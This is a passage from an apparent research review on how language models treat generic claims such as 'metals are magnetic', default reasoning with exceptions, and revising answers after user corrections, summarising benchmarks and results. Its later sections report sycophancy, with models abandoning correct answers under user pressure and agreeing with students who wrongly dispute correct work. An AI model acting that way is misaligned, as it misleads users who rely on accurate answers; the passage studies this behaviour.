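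The last test adds a distracting animal. The model reads "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin", and passes if it assigns a higher probability to "Therefore, a wug can fly" than to "Therefore, a dax can fly". The average pass rate fell to 47%, no better than guessing. It was 59% when the penguin sentence came first, which suggests that the animal mentioned last influenced the models.

The effect of order was strongest in the larger models that read from left to right. GPT-J scored 26 points below chance, even on properties for which it had correctly chosen the robin over the penguin in the plain sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was also below chance on a small sample. So a model can give the wrong answer about a dax even when it has the right information about penguins and holds no over-general belief about birds. Misra and colleagues gave the models no instructions or worked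 examples, either of which might have helped, and did not test whether people would make the same mistake.

### Do relevant details make a difference?

An over-general belief should also show up as indifference to details that matter. Most people would expect a red aeroplane to be fast, but not one with a broken engine. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested whether models make such distinctions. They compared how readily a model continues five kinds of sentence with the word "fast":

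| Context | Beginning of the sentence | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Airplanes with strong engines are | G(str) |
| Plain | Airplanes are | G(base) |
| Irrelevant | Red airplanes are | G(inv) |
| Weakening | Airplanes with broken engines are | G(weak) |
| Contradicting | Slow airplanes are | G(err) |

The measure, G, is the gap between the log-probability of the target word and that of the word the model finds most probable:

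G = log p(target word) − log p(most probable word)

G is 0 if "fast" is the model's top choice and negative otherwise. For example, if the model gives "fast" a probability of 5% and its top choice 20%, G is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4. A model that understands when aeroplanes are fast should produce this order:

G(str) > G(base) ≳ G(inv) > G(weak) > G(err)

The sign ≳ means "greater than or about equal to". Each neighbouring pair in the order is a separate test, and a model that guessed would pass each one about half the time.

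Mun and colleagues tested the models on 199 pairs, each made up of a category and a feature. People had supplied 100 of the pairs in earlier studies, including facts about objects (lemons are yellow) and stereotypes about nationality and gender. The other 99 came from the models' own output. The models were ten sizes of Pythia, a family released in 2023, and two sizes of OLMo 3, from 2025. The developers of both families published the training text, so the researchers could also look for causes.

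| Test | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Strengthening above plain | Fell from 81.9% (Pythia, 14 million parameters) to 51.3% (Pythia, 6.9 billion) and 49.7% (OLMo 3, 32 billion) |
| Plain above or about equal to irrelevant | Rose from 71.4% (Pythia, 14 million) to 95.5% (Pythia, 2.8 and 6.9 billion) |
| Irrelevant above weakening | 44.7 to 58.3%, depending on the model |
| Weakening above contradicting | 10.1 to 24.1%, depending on the model |

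The third row is the best evidence of over-general beliefs. When models had to rank a red aeroplane above one with a broken engine, they performed at about chance, and larger models were no better. The rise in the second row may not be an improvement, because a model also passes that test if the word "red" makes "fast" much less likely. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the bare statement "airplanes are fast", which would explain both the rise in the second row and the fall in the first.

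The last row is so far below chance that it needs another explanation. Models usually gave "fast" a higher probability after "slow airplanes are" than after "airplanes with broken engines are", probably because "slow" and "fast" often appear close together in text. If so, G partly measures word association rather than what the model believes about airplanes.

The measure agreed well (a correlation of 0.88) with a separate check, in which another model classified free continuations by whether they attributed the feature to the category. However, all the models tested were base models, which only continue text. A model trained to answer questions might do better if a user asked it directly whether a plane with a broken engine is fast.

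### Where over-general beliefs may come from

Mun and colleagues classified up to 4,000 excerpts from the training text for each pair, to see whether the way the text expressed a claim affected how well a model learned it. Models tended to do better when more excerpts described a situation that makes the feature apply, and worse when more of them just repeated the rule. For example, the pair linking blueberries with being rich in antioxidants had one of the lowest scores, and plain repetition made up 67% of its excerpts, against a median of 0.7% across all pairs. But the correlations were weak, at most about 0.2, and few were statistically significant.

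To test cause and effect, the researchers trained a model with 68 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. They added stories about two invented categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. Each version of the model read a different kind of story about them:

| Stories about the invented categories | Average pass rate | Plain above or about equal to irrelevant |
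|---|---|---|
| Random mixture of all kinds | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| All kinds, from easy to hard | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Situations that explain why the rule holds or fails | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Repetition of the rule | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Varied individuals who fit the rule | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Exceptions, with no explanation | about 0.40 | 0.17 |

Repetition preserved the rule best but made the model insensitive to context. Adding a detail that strengthened the rule, such as valins having no money, made "poor" more probable than in the plain sentence only 3% of the time. Stories that explained why the rule holds or fails raised this to 62% but left the general rule weaker. The mixture did best overall.

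In one pair of sample completions, both versions continued a story that began "Once upon a time, there was a valin". The version trained on repetition made the valin poor. The version trained on all kinds of story, from easy to hard, wrote about a valin called Nira, who was not poor and had a big, shiny car, but it still completed "The valins are" with "poor". A model should treat a generic statement this way, as a rule that allows for individuals like Nira.

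Mun and colleagues write that training on exceptions largely erased the general rule. "Erased" is misleading, because their instructions for these stories forbade any mention of the rule. That version of the model had never read that valins are poor, so it had no rule to erase. A model that a user corrects has already learned the rule, perhaps from thousands of sentences. The low score of 0.17 therefore doesn't show that a user's exceptions would erase a rule the model already knows.

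The differences in the average pass rate are also small, and even the mixture passed only about half the tests. The error margins reflect variation late in training, not variation across training runs, so another run might reorder some of the close results. The large effects on single tests, such as 0.90 against 0.17, are more convincing.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a model is more likely to overgeneralise when its training text repeats a rule without describing when it applies. A model could well have come to believe that magnets attract all metals in this way, if its training text often mentions magnets attracting metal objects but seldom explains which metals. Neither experiment tested that example.

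### Newer models, and why a false generic can sound right

The tests with "all" used models from 2023 or earlier. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but asked them only about generics. The models did not accept every generic about a common property. Most of the larger ones rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are. Acceptance depended most on whether the model judged the statement factually accurate.

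Models also seem to detect when a claim goes too far. In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to a statement claiming more than it should. Strengthening this pattern made all six models less likely to accept generics. Abassy and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a 2026 study by Peters and others, in which models rated generics from scientific writing as more credible and more widely applicable than people did.

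Their work also suggests why a false generic such as "metals are magnetic" might sound right. They started from a formula that Ryu and others had fitted to people's judgements in 2022:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Here A is how acceptable the generic is, from −3 to 3. P is how likely a member of the category is to have the property, from 0 to 100. C, called *cue validity*, is how strongly the property indicates the category, from −3 to 3. A high C can make people accept a generic even when P is low. For example, "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds right even though few mosquitoes carry it, because an insect that carries malaria is very likely to be a mosquito. Abassy and colleagues found that models weigh P and C much as people do, although the pattern is less clear.

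For "metals are magnetic", P should be low for anyone who considers the full range of metals, but C is very high because almost anything that sticks to a magnet is a metal. With invented ratings of 20 for P and 3 for C, the formula gives about 1.9, a clear acceptance. If sticking to a magnet were no guide to whether something is metal (a C of 0), the result would be about −1.0, a rejection. So a person or a model could accept "metals are magnetic" by confusing it with the nearly true claim that magnetic things are metals. A model that also checks the claim against what it knows about copper, aluminium and gold has good reason to reject it.

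## Does a model apply an exception stated in its prompt to new cases?

Suppose a user writes "a magnet cannot attract copper" and then asks whether a magnet will pick up a copper pan. To answer correctly, a model has to connect the fact about copper to the pan and let that fact override its general belief that magnets attract metals. Older models often failed at one of these steps. The strongest models tested in 2026 usually managed both, at least when the prompt contained all the relevant rules.

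### Connecting the new case to the stated fact

*Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) studied how a model combines a fact supplied by a user with what it already knows. In the paper's main example, a model wrongly denies that a whale has a belly button, and the user tells it that mammals have belly buttons. If the model combines this with its knowledge that whales are mammals, it can correct its answer without retraining.

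The researchers used RoBERTa, a small word-predicting model from 2019, which first had to be trained on the task. They trained it on about 31,000 generated examples, each with a list of statements and a claim to mark as true or false. They removed linking facts such as "a whale is a mammal" from half of the examples so that the model had to rely on what it had already learned. Without this step, it learned to answer "false" whenever the linking fact was absent.

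They then tested the model on claims about things that had not appeared in its training examples. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the model read before judging the claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.2% |
| The general rule, without the linking fact | 88.8% |
| The general rule and the linking fact | 99.7% |

Most errors in the middle row came from gaps in the model's knowledge. The researchers asked the model separately about the linking facts, and included misleading statements such as "a whale is a fish". It judged 99.7% of the claims correctly when it had all the linking facts right, 70.0% when it had some of them wrong, and only 13.0% when it had all of them wrong. Supplying the correct facts wherever the model was mistaken raised its overall accuracy from 88.8% to 98.3%. The pattern was similar for made-up properties ("a toucan is a group-1"), where the model could not have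 known the answer beforehand.

A copper pan is an easy case because its name includes the fact that it is copper. A penny is harder, and in the TeachMe dialogue the user had to tell the system that a penny is copper. But most British pennies minted since late 1992 are copper-plated steel, and a magnet does pick them up. A model that assumes such a penny is solid copper will wrongly apply the exception to it.

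The whale example is the reverse of an exception, because the user supplies a general rule that gives a property to a whole category, while an exception takes a property away from part of one. Some of the test claims came closer. For example, the model had to reject "a salmon has a belly button" on the grounds that fish do not have them, which is the same inference as the one from copper to the pan. But the prompt did not say that all animals have belly buttons, so the fact about fish had no broader rule to override.

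### Does the exception override the rule?

Allaway and McKeown's DEFREASING dataset adds that conflict. In the example about the Wumox, the invented kind of cat, the rule is that cats sleep in trees, and the model judges how an added fact affects the conclusion that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The table shows the five kinds of added fact with the accuracy of two of the 12 models, and splits the exceptions by whether the Wumox is a cheetah or just a cat.

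| Added information | Right answer | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats that sleep in trees | More likely | 100% | 1% |
| Koalas are not cats, but they sleep in trees | More likely | 94% | 0% |
| Cheetahs are cats that do not sleep in trees (the Wumox is a cat) | Less likely | 94% | 99% |
| Cheetahs do not sleep in trees (the Wumox is a cheetah) | Less likely | 100% | 99% |
| Dogs are not cats, and they do not sleep in trees | No impact | 0% | 100% |
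| Cats sleep in beds | No impact | 2% | 94% |

Llama 3 had the best overall result, an F1 score of 0.64. F1 combines how many cases of each answer a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that answer, and a perfect score is 1. This overall score is a poor guide to how well a model recognises exceptions. Both models in the table recognised nearly all of them, while Llama 2 recognised only 23% when the Wumox was just a cat and 41% when it was a cheetah.

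Llama 3's success is less impressive than it looks, because it also failed to see that dogs are irrelevant. In most of the models, the word "not" in the added information went together with more answers of "less likely". Llama 3 may therefore have been reacting partly to the word and not to the relation between cheetahs and cats. GPT-4o gives better evidence of reasoning, since it treated cheetahs as relevant and dogs as irrelevant. Its F1 score was only 0.40 because it almost never accepted that a confirming example makes the conclusion more likely, which matters little to a user who is supplying an exception. (Allaway and McKeown tested the GPT models on only 200 of the 8,726 rules, to save money.)

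DEFREASING counts "less likely" as correct in both rows about cheetahs, although the exception overturns the conclusion only when the Wumox is a cheetah. So a high score doesn't show that a model would give a firm "no" about the copper pan while staying unsure about the aluminium foil.

Knowledge of real animals sometimes interfered with the models' answers. When the Wumox was just a cat, the models did 8 percentage points worse on average if the exception named a real subtype rather than an invented one, and GPT-4 did 34 points worse. Some of these errors may be reasonable, though. In a check on 390 questions, human annotators agreed with each other only 40% of the time about exceptions with real subtypes. One such exception was that moose that have lost their teeth do not have teeth, which a reader could fairly decide is irrelevant to other moose.

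### One exceptional dog and the other dogs

An exception can also concern a single individual, and the rule should then still hold for the others. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested this in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, with 28 models released in 2024 or earlier. They turned each of 20 patterns of default reasoning from the research literature into yes-or-no questions asking whether we can reasonably infer a conclusion from the statements given. The table gives average scores over all the models.

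| What the model read | Question | Right answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have tails. David is a dog. | Does David have a tail? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Dogs have tails. Chuck is a dog. Chuck has no tail. | Does Chuck have a tail? | No | 87.0% |
| Dogs have tails. David and Chuck are dogs. Chuck has no tail. | Does David have a tail? | Yes | 59.2% |
| The same, but Chuck is only *possibly* an exception. | Does David have a tail? | Yes | 62.1% |

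The models were better at accepting the exception for Chuck than at keeping the rule for David. Their average score on David was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the newer and larger models did well on David too, but some did not. For example, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored no better than chance, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored well below chance.

The pattern closest to the copper pan is the Penguin Principle, in which a fact about a subtype overrides a fact about its category. It is one of 15 patterns on which experts largely agree. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 96% over these 15, and three other models scored above 92%. Seven models scored near chance and three far below it. These averages are only weak evidence about any single pattern. If all 15 count equally, missing every question on one pattern lowers the average by 6.7 points, so a model with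 96% can't have failed the Penguin Principle altogether, but it could have missed about half of those questions.

Scores varied more when neither category lay inside the other, as in the puzzle about Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. The better Claude models correctly declined to draw a conclusion more than 80% of the time. Scores for models in the GPT-4 family ranged from below chance to 100%.

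The experiment also tested whether the models treated "dogs have tails" as meaning "all dogs have tails". For eight of the patterns, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether the conclusion *deductively* follows, meaning that it must be true if the premises are. "Chuck is cute" doesn't follow deductively from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", because a generic allows exceptions. The models got only 25% of such questions right, compared with 75% when the premise was "all cats are cute" and the conclusion did follow. They may have read the generic as a universal claim, or they may have ignored the word "deductively" and answered "yes" to anything plausible.

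Despite this confusion, the models usually accepted a direct exception. One set of questions stated that all members of a category have a property and that a certain member lacks it. These premises contradict each other, so in classical logic they imply anything, including that this member has the property. Asked whether it does, the models answered "yes" only 7% of the time. They followed the exception in the other 93%, even though the rule contained the word "all".

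### Exceptions that arrive during a conversation

Users often correct a model after it has answered. To imitate this, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated 900 conversations in *DERELAB*. In each, the model is given rules about invented things with names like "Zibber" and answers a question. It then receives new facts one at a time and answers again after each. A separate program computes the correct answer at every turn. The nine models included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini. The researchers ran one of the others, Qwen3-32B, both with and without a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length before answering.

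Two of the three types of conversation are about nested categories. A broad category has a property, and the question is about one of the narrowest categories inside it. A new fact may then make a category in between an exception, as "a magnet cannot attract copper" does in the copper pan example. A later fact may restore the property for a narrower category, such as copper pans with a steel base.

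The third type uses chains of defaults, for example that red objects are generally cubic and that cubic objects generally do not roll. A new fact may break the chain in the middle. The generator randomly picks one of two wordings, an outright denial of the property or a statement that the object "is an exception to the rule", and the scores below combine the two. The table covers only turns where the model had just answered "yes".

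| Model | Categories: kept "yes" after a supporting fact | Categories: changed to "no" after an exception | Chains of defaults: changed to "no" after an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 97.3% | 90.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.8% | 71.2% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.5% | 68.6% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, not thinking | 91.8% | 62.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 53.5% | 14.9% |
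| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 25.5% | 54.9% |

Sadhu and colleagues interpret the gap between supporting and opposing facts as confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs. The middle column of scores is most relevant to corrections like the one about copper. GPT-5-mini almost always applied the exception to the narrower category, while GPT-5.1 failed to more than a quarter of the time.

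The last column is harder to interpret because "no" is not obviously the right answer when a chain breaks. If a red object turns out not to be cubic, we lose our reason to think that it doesn't roll, but we have not learned that it rolls. "Unknown" would be a reasonable answer, but these scores count only "no" as correct. GPT-5-mini may well have answered "unknown" often. When asked how the new fact affected the conclusion, it answered "weakened" 95% of the time, and it kept its first answer in only 2% of the cases where the right answer had changed by the end. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of those cases, so its low score is partly due to not revising its answers when given new facts.

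Some conversations also tested whether models apply an exception outside its scope. In these, the new fact was about a neighbouring category and should not have changed the answer, just as a fact about copper should not change the answer about an iron nail. On the smaller category trees, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after 96% of such facts, and Llama 3.1 8B after 48%. Llama switched to a wrong answer more than a third of the time. On larger trees, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell to 79%, but it still rarely switched to a wrong answer, so most of its errors there repeated wrong answers it had given before the new fact.

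For Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, each extra level between the exception and the category in question lowered the probability of the right answer by 6 to 7 percentage points, but GPT-5.1 showed no such decline. The invented names in the category trees may also make the task harder than it would be in real use. When the researchers used real names instead, all seven models that they retested improved, and Gemma 4 12B rose from 66% to 90%.

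A model can also pass a test about exceptions simply by changing its answer whenever the user brings up something new. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten models of 4 to 32 billion parameters for this. Their simplest task was to pick the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if no candidate had priority. The user then withdrew the priority. When this made a different candidate the right choice, the models changed their answer correctly 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, the models kept their answer only 46.7% of the time.

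Withdrawing a fact is different from stating an exception, but the iron nail example poses a similar problem, because a model that stops relying on "metals are magnetic" should still retain its separate evidence about iron.

### Does it help to reason first?

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is told to write out its reasoning before it answers. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by an average of 11.14 points.

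The average makes the problem look more widespread than it was. Yi 34B and two sizes of Llama 2 lost between 33 and 42 points each, while the other 15 models lost 5.6 points on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost nothing, and one version of GPT-4o gained 17 points. Across all 28 models, the average loss was only 3.9 points because some weak models gained a lot. Looking only at models that did well with the short prompt also inflates the loss, since some of them probably did well because that prompt happened to suit them.

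In one of the mistakes, Gemini 1.5 Flash read that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank and Henry are hummingbirds, and that Frank doesn't drink nectar. The question was whether we can "defeasibly infer" that Henry drinks nectar. The model reasoned that he probably does, but answered "no" because the conclusion could turn out to be false. It applied the exception sensibly but misunderstood the question, since a defeasible inference is one that could turn out to be false. A user who simply asked whether Henry drinks nectar would probably have got a better answer.

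In later studies, models generally did better when they reasoned before answering. Thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's rate of correct revision from 62.3% to 90.8% in the category conversations of Sadhu and colleagues, and from 30.7% to 87.3% in their chains of defaults. Park and colleagues found that a brief written reason raised their models' accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when the existing answer was still right, but hardly affected it when the answer should change (91.8% against 93.1%).

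### Exceptions to exceptions in stronger models

Laws and insurance policies often contain exceptions to exceptions, which are a harder test. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models the full text of a set of rules and the details of a case, then asked for a decision. One set imitates an insurance policy for building projects. The policy doesn't pay for damage done in order to reach a defective part. As an exception, it covers this damage for projects worth at least £100 million, unless the defect was in the design. Projects worth at least £500 million are covered even then. So the policy should not pay for this damage on a £200 million project with a design defect.

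| Model | Insurance cases right, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65 of 74 |

Simpson and colleagues work for a company that develops a rival program for applying such rules, so they had no commercial reason to overstate the language models' performance. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases and their answers. The team then wrote 20 cases meant to be especially difficult. GPT-5.4 solved all of them at low reasoning effort, while the other three set-ups, one of which used Claude Opus 4.7, all failed the same case.

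Between March and April, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a set of invented rules for certifying spacecraft crews rose from 61 to 67 out of 68 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 62 to 60. Simpson and colleagues attribute such changes to unannounced updates to the models. In all seven of its March errors, Opus 4.6 refused someone who qualified through an exemption. It made the same error in all ten further attempts at each of those cases, so the errors were not due to chance.

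When the researchers made the prompt more explicit by telling the model to consider each exemption separately, it wrongly refused four people instead of seven. But it also approved 20 who did not qualify, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. A user who tries to fix a missed exception by telling the model to look harder for exceptions could likewise cause it to grant exceptions that don't apply.

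These results show that strong models can apply even complicated exceptions to new cases when the prompt spells out every rule. The user's one-sentence correction about copper is simpler, but it has to override a belief the model learned in training, that metals are magnetic. In the insurance cases, the model reads both the rules and their exceptions in the same document.

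## Does a model give up too much, or accept exceptions that are false?

A user who tells a model that penguins don't fly usually wants it to change its answer about penguins and keep its answers about robins and about birds in general. Several small models from 2023 could not do this reliably, and often gave up a generalisation after an unrelated remark. If the user is wrong, the model should keep its original answer. Models differ widely in how well they do this, but those that resist false corrections tend to resist true ones too.

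### Does "birds fly" survive the penguin?

In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) tested seven open-weight models, including Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Each test was a short conversation. For example, the user asked whether "birds fly" is true, and the model's answer was "yes". The user then said that penguins don't fly and repeated the question. In other versions, the user instead gave a supporting example ("owls fly") or an irrelevant statement ("hoes can be used to cut grass").

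The tests used two datasets. The first had about 650 everyday generics, and each model was tested only on those it had accepted, so agreement started at 100%. The second had 260 abstract pairs, such as "birds have property P" and "eagles do not have property P", so the model could not rely on what it knew about birds. Agreement also started at 100% in this dataset.

| Remark before the repeated question | Agreement with everyday generics | Agreement with abstract generics |
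|---|---|---|
| An exception | Fell in all seven models | Fell in all seven, to 0% in four |
| A supporting example | Fell in all seven, but stayed fairly high | Above 90% in three models, below 10% in Mixtral |
| An irrelevant statement | Below 50% in four models | Below 20% in five models |

Leidinger and colleagues conclude that the drop in models' agreement with generics after exceptions matches human default reasoning, but this is hard to reconcile with their own description of such reasoning. They write that people keep believing "birds fly" when they hear about penguins, and that only a classical reasoner, who takes the sentence to mean "all birds fly", would reject it. By that standard, the models that dropped the generic reasoned classically. A default reasoner would keep the generic and withdraw only the conclusion that a particular bird, Tweety, flies, and only on learning that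 she is a penguin.

The drop is easier to justify for the abstract pairs. If all we know about property P is that birds have it and eagles don't, the eagles are a good reason to doubt the generic, and a yes-or-no question can't record a small loss of confidence. But "birds fly" has plenty of other support, and this reasoning doesn't justify a drop after a remark about hoes.

Repeating the question may have suggested to the models that their first answer was wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement also fell when the researchers put the remark and the question in a single message. Some models seem to have changed their answers whatever the user said. When a model had initially rejected a generic, both irrelevant statements and exceptions made it more likely to accept the generic, though exceptions should have had the opposite effect. The best performer was OpenHermes,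 a version of Mistral 7B with extra training, partly on code. Its agreement stayed above 85% after irrelevant statements on both datasets.

Given these results, a successful correction can be misleading. A model that stops saying "metals are magnetic" after hearing about copper has improved, since that generic is false. But if it would also have stopped after hearing about hoes, it has not learned anything from the fact about copper.

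*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 models on whether to withdraw a conclusion after reading new information. In one example, a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one. The model then reads either that she will study late if the library stays open, or that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. People tend to withdraw the conclusion in the first case, because the library might close, and keep it in the second. The best models averaged about 50% across the two kinds of case, no better than a model that never changed its answer, and models that were better at withdrawing conclusions were usually worse at keeping them. However, the question asked what "necessarily" follows, and in strict logic the conclusion follows in both cases, so some of the models' errors may come from taking the question literally.

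### Revising the rule or doubting the observation

When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed that another planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether models protect general knowledge in the same way. They used 1,709 cases in which an observation conflicts with a scientific generalisation. For example, sharks live in oceans, but someone reports a shark in a freshwater lake.

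They gave nine models three tasks:

- explanation: choose between denying the generalisation outright ("sharks do not live in oceans") and pointing to a special circumstance or a mistaken observation
- revision: choose which statement to revise, the generalisation or a claim that there was no special circumstance or mistake
- conclusion: read the generalisation and the observation, and write what follows

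The table shows how often five of the models protected the generalisation.

| Model | Explanation | Revision | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.7% | 23.2% | 15.0% |
| Phi-2 | 90.9% | 62.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.3% | 42.8% | 38.4% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1% | 7.1% | 9.9% |

Ten people did the first two tasks, five on each, and each person answered 100 questions. On the revision task, three of the five protected the generalisation more than half the time, and the other two still did so more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

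The explanation and revision tasks are not equally hard, which may explain why GPT-4 fell from 79.5% on the first to 15.6% on the second. In the explanation task, the rival answer is a wild overreaction to one shark. In the revision task, protecting the generalisation means choosing to revise an easily misread negative statement, such as the claim that no extraordinary predators are driving young amphibians onto land. Revising "sharks live in oceans" might also just mean adding "mostly", which would be sensible because some sharks live in fresh water. The results are better evidence that the wording of the choice affects whether a model keeps a generalisation than that GPT-4 readily abandons what it knows.

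The third task raises a similar problem. Given "cardboard is always nonmagnetic" and a report of some magnetic cardboard, the GPT models and Phi-2 tended to conclude that not all cardboard is nonmagnetic. Kim and Thorne count this as a failure to protect general knowledge, though they grant that the conclusion is perfectly logical. If the report is true, one exception does refute an "always" claim.

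The models rarely questioned whether the observation was correct. They kept the generalisation less often when this meant doubting the observation than when they could blame some outside factor. For example, when given "I observed that the kidney is not located in the abdomen", GPT-4 revised its belief about where kidneys are rather than the claim that the observer had made no mistake. Most people would suspect the observer. Users can easily correct a model with this tendency, but they can also easily mislead it if they are wrong.

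### Keeping an answer that has other support

A model should also keep an answer that loses one reason but still has another, as with the iron nail. The ten models that Park and colleagues tested often failed to do this on the simple task of choosing between candidates by priority and score, and two sets of logic problems showed the same pattern. On one set, the models were right 30.9% of the time when the answer should stay and 81.3% when it should change. On the other, the figures were 28.6% and 42.3%. The difficulty of the problems explains part of this, since the models had answered only 63% and 53% of them correctly before the user withdrew anything. On short stories that require tracking changes over time, the models did better when the answer should stay (64.5%) than when it should change (56.4%).

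The written reasoning of some models suggests one cause. After a candidate lost priority, the models treated it as disqualified and compared only the others. This is like taking "not all metals are magnetic" to mean that no metal is magnetic.

Telling the models to check what evidence remained helped less than letting them write a brief reason first. In five of the models, the instruction added 8.6 percentage points on the simple task and an average of 3.2 across all four tasks.

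Training on the simple task raised the share of cases where Qwen3 14B kept the right answer on that task from 17.1% to 99.8%. But the five models trained on it gained only 2 to 6 points on average when they had to keep an answer in the other three tasks. They probably learned the format of the task more than a general skill of checking what still supports an answer.

### A false correction: the British penny

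The user in the TeachMe dialogue says that a penny is copper, which is false for most British pennies now in use. Since September 1992, the Royal Mint has made one-penny and two-pence coins from copper-plated steel, which magnets attract. Older British pennies are bronze (97% copper, 2.5% zinc and 0.5% tin, according to the Royal Mint's specification), and magnets don't attract them. Magnets also don't attract American pennies, which have been made of zinc with a thin copper plating since the early 1980s.

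The table shows what happens to a model's beliefs about three coins when the model starts from "metals are magnetic" and then accepts both of the user's statements, that a penny is copper and that a magnet cannot attract copper.

| Coin | Does a magnet attract it? | Answer before the correction | Answer after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| British penny from 1985 | No | Yes (wrong) | No (right) |
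| British penny from 2005 | Yes | Yes (right, for a bad reason) | No (wrong) |
| American penny from 2005 | No | Yes (wrong) | No (right, for a bad reason) |

For the British coin from 2005, the correction replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The user rejected TeachMe's original premise that a penny is made of magnetic metal, which was close to the truth for this coin. An edit-success test that only checked whether the model adopted the user's answer would still count the correction as a success.

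The exception fact is true in all three rows, since a magnet does not attract copper. The false statement is the one that links the coin to copper, so checking only the exception would miss the error. The two kinds of British penny are easy to confuse because they have the same colour, weight and diameter.

A good answer to "a penny is copper" is that it depends on the country and the date. The model could then ask for both, or suggest trying a magnet. If the user replies that a magnet did not pick up their British penny, that is good evidence that the coin is bronze and dates from 1992 or earlier. Simply stating that pennies are copper is much weaker evidence, because many people would assume this from the colour.

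Even the rule about dates has an exception. In 1998 the Royal Mint struck two-pence pieces in both bronze and copper-plated steel, so the date on one of those coins doesn't show whether it is magnetic. A model that accepted "British copper coins made after 1992 are magnetic" without qualification would acquire a new over-general belief from a correct source.

### How often do models accept false corrections?

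*Sycophancy* is the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken opinion. Experiments on it mostly use factual questions or exercises, and none of those below tested exceptions to a general claim. But in them, as in the penny example, the user contradicts a right answer without good evidence.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether four small open-weight models keep right answers when challenged and correct wrong ones when given evidence. If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with relevant evidence, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

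| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user gave the same note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones on good evidence. Three of the four models abandoned more than 90% of their right answers on one set of fact-checking questions. When given reference notes with true corrections, the models corrected the smallest share of wrong answers, only 7 to 17%, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, which are the closest to "metals are magnetic". This may be partly because the researchers drew the notes from Wikipedia pages that did not always address the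 misconception directly.

Newer open-weight models still give in fairly often. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested models as tutors in statics, the study of forces in structures at rest. A student presents correct work but insists that it is wrong. Three open-weight models agreed with the student on 34.6% of the problems they could solve themselves, ranging from 20.0% for MiniMax-M3 to 50.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash. These figures exclude problems a model couldn't solve, because it may reject the right answer to those out of ignorance. Two of the three did worse under this pressure than every proprietary model in the test.

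The leading companies' models have also become harder to talk out of basic facts. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, argued with models over many turns about claims such as the Earth being round. Models available in February 2026 generally maintained these claims for longer than those from October 2025, though not always to the end of the conversation.

### Does resisting false corrections mean resisting true ones?

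The four models rank in the same order in every column of Ma and colleagues' table. Qwen3 8B yielded least to pressure and also learned least from evidence. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but a study of stronger models found a similar result.

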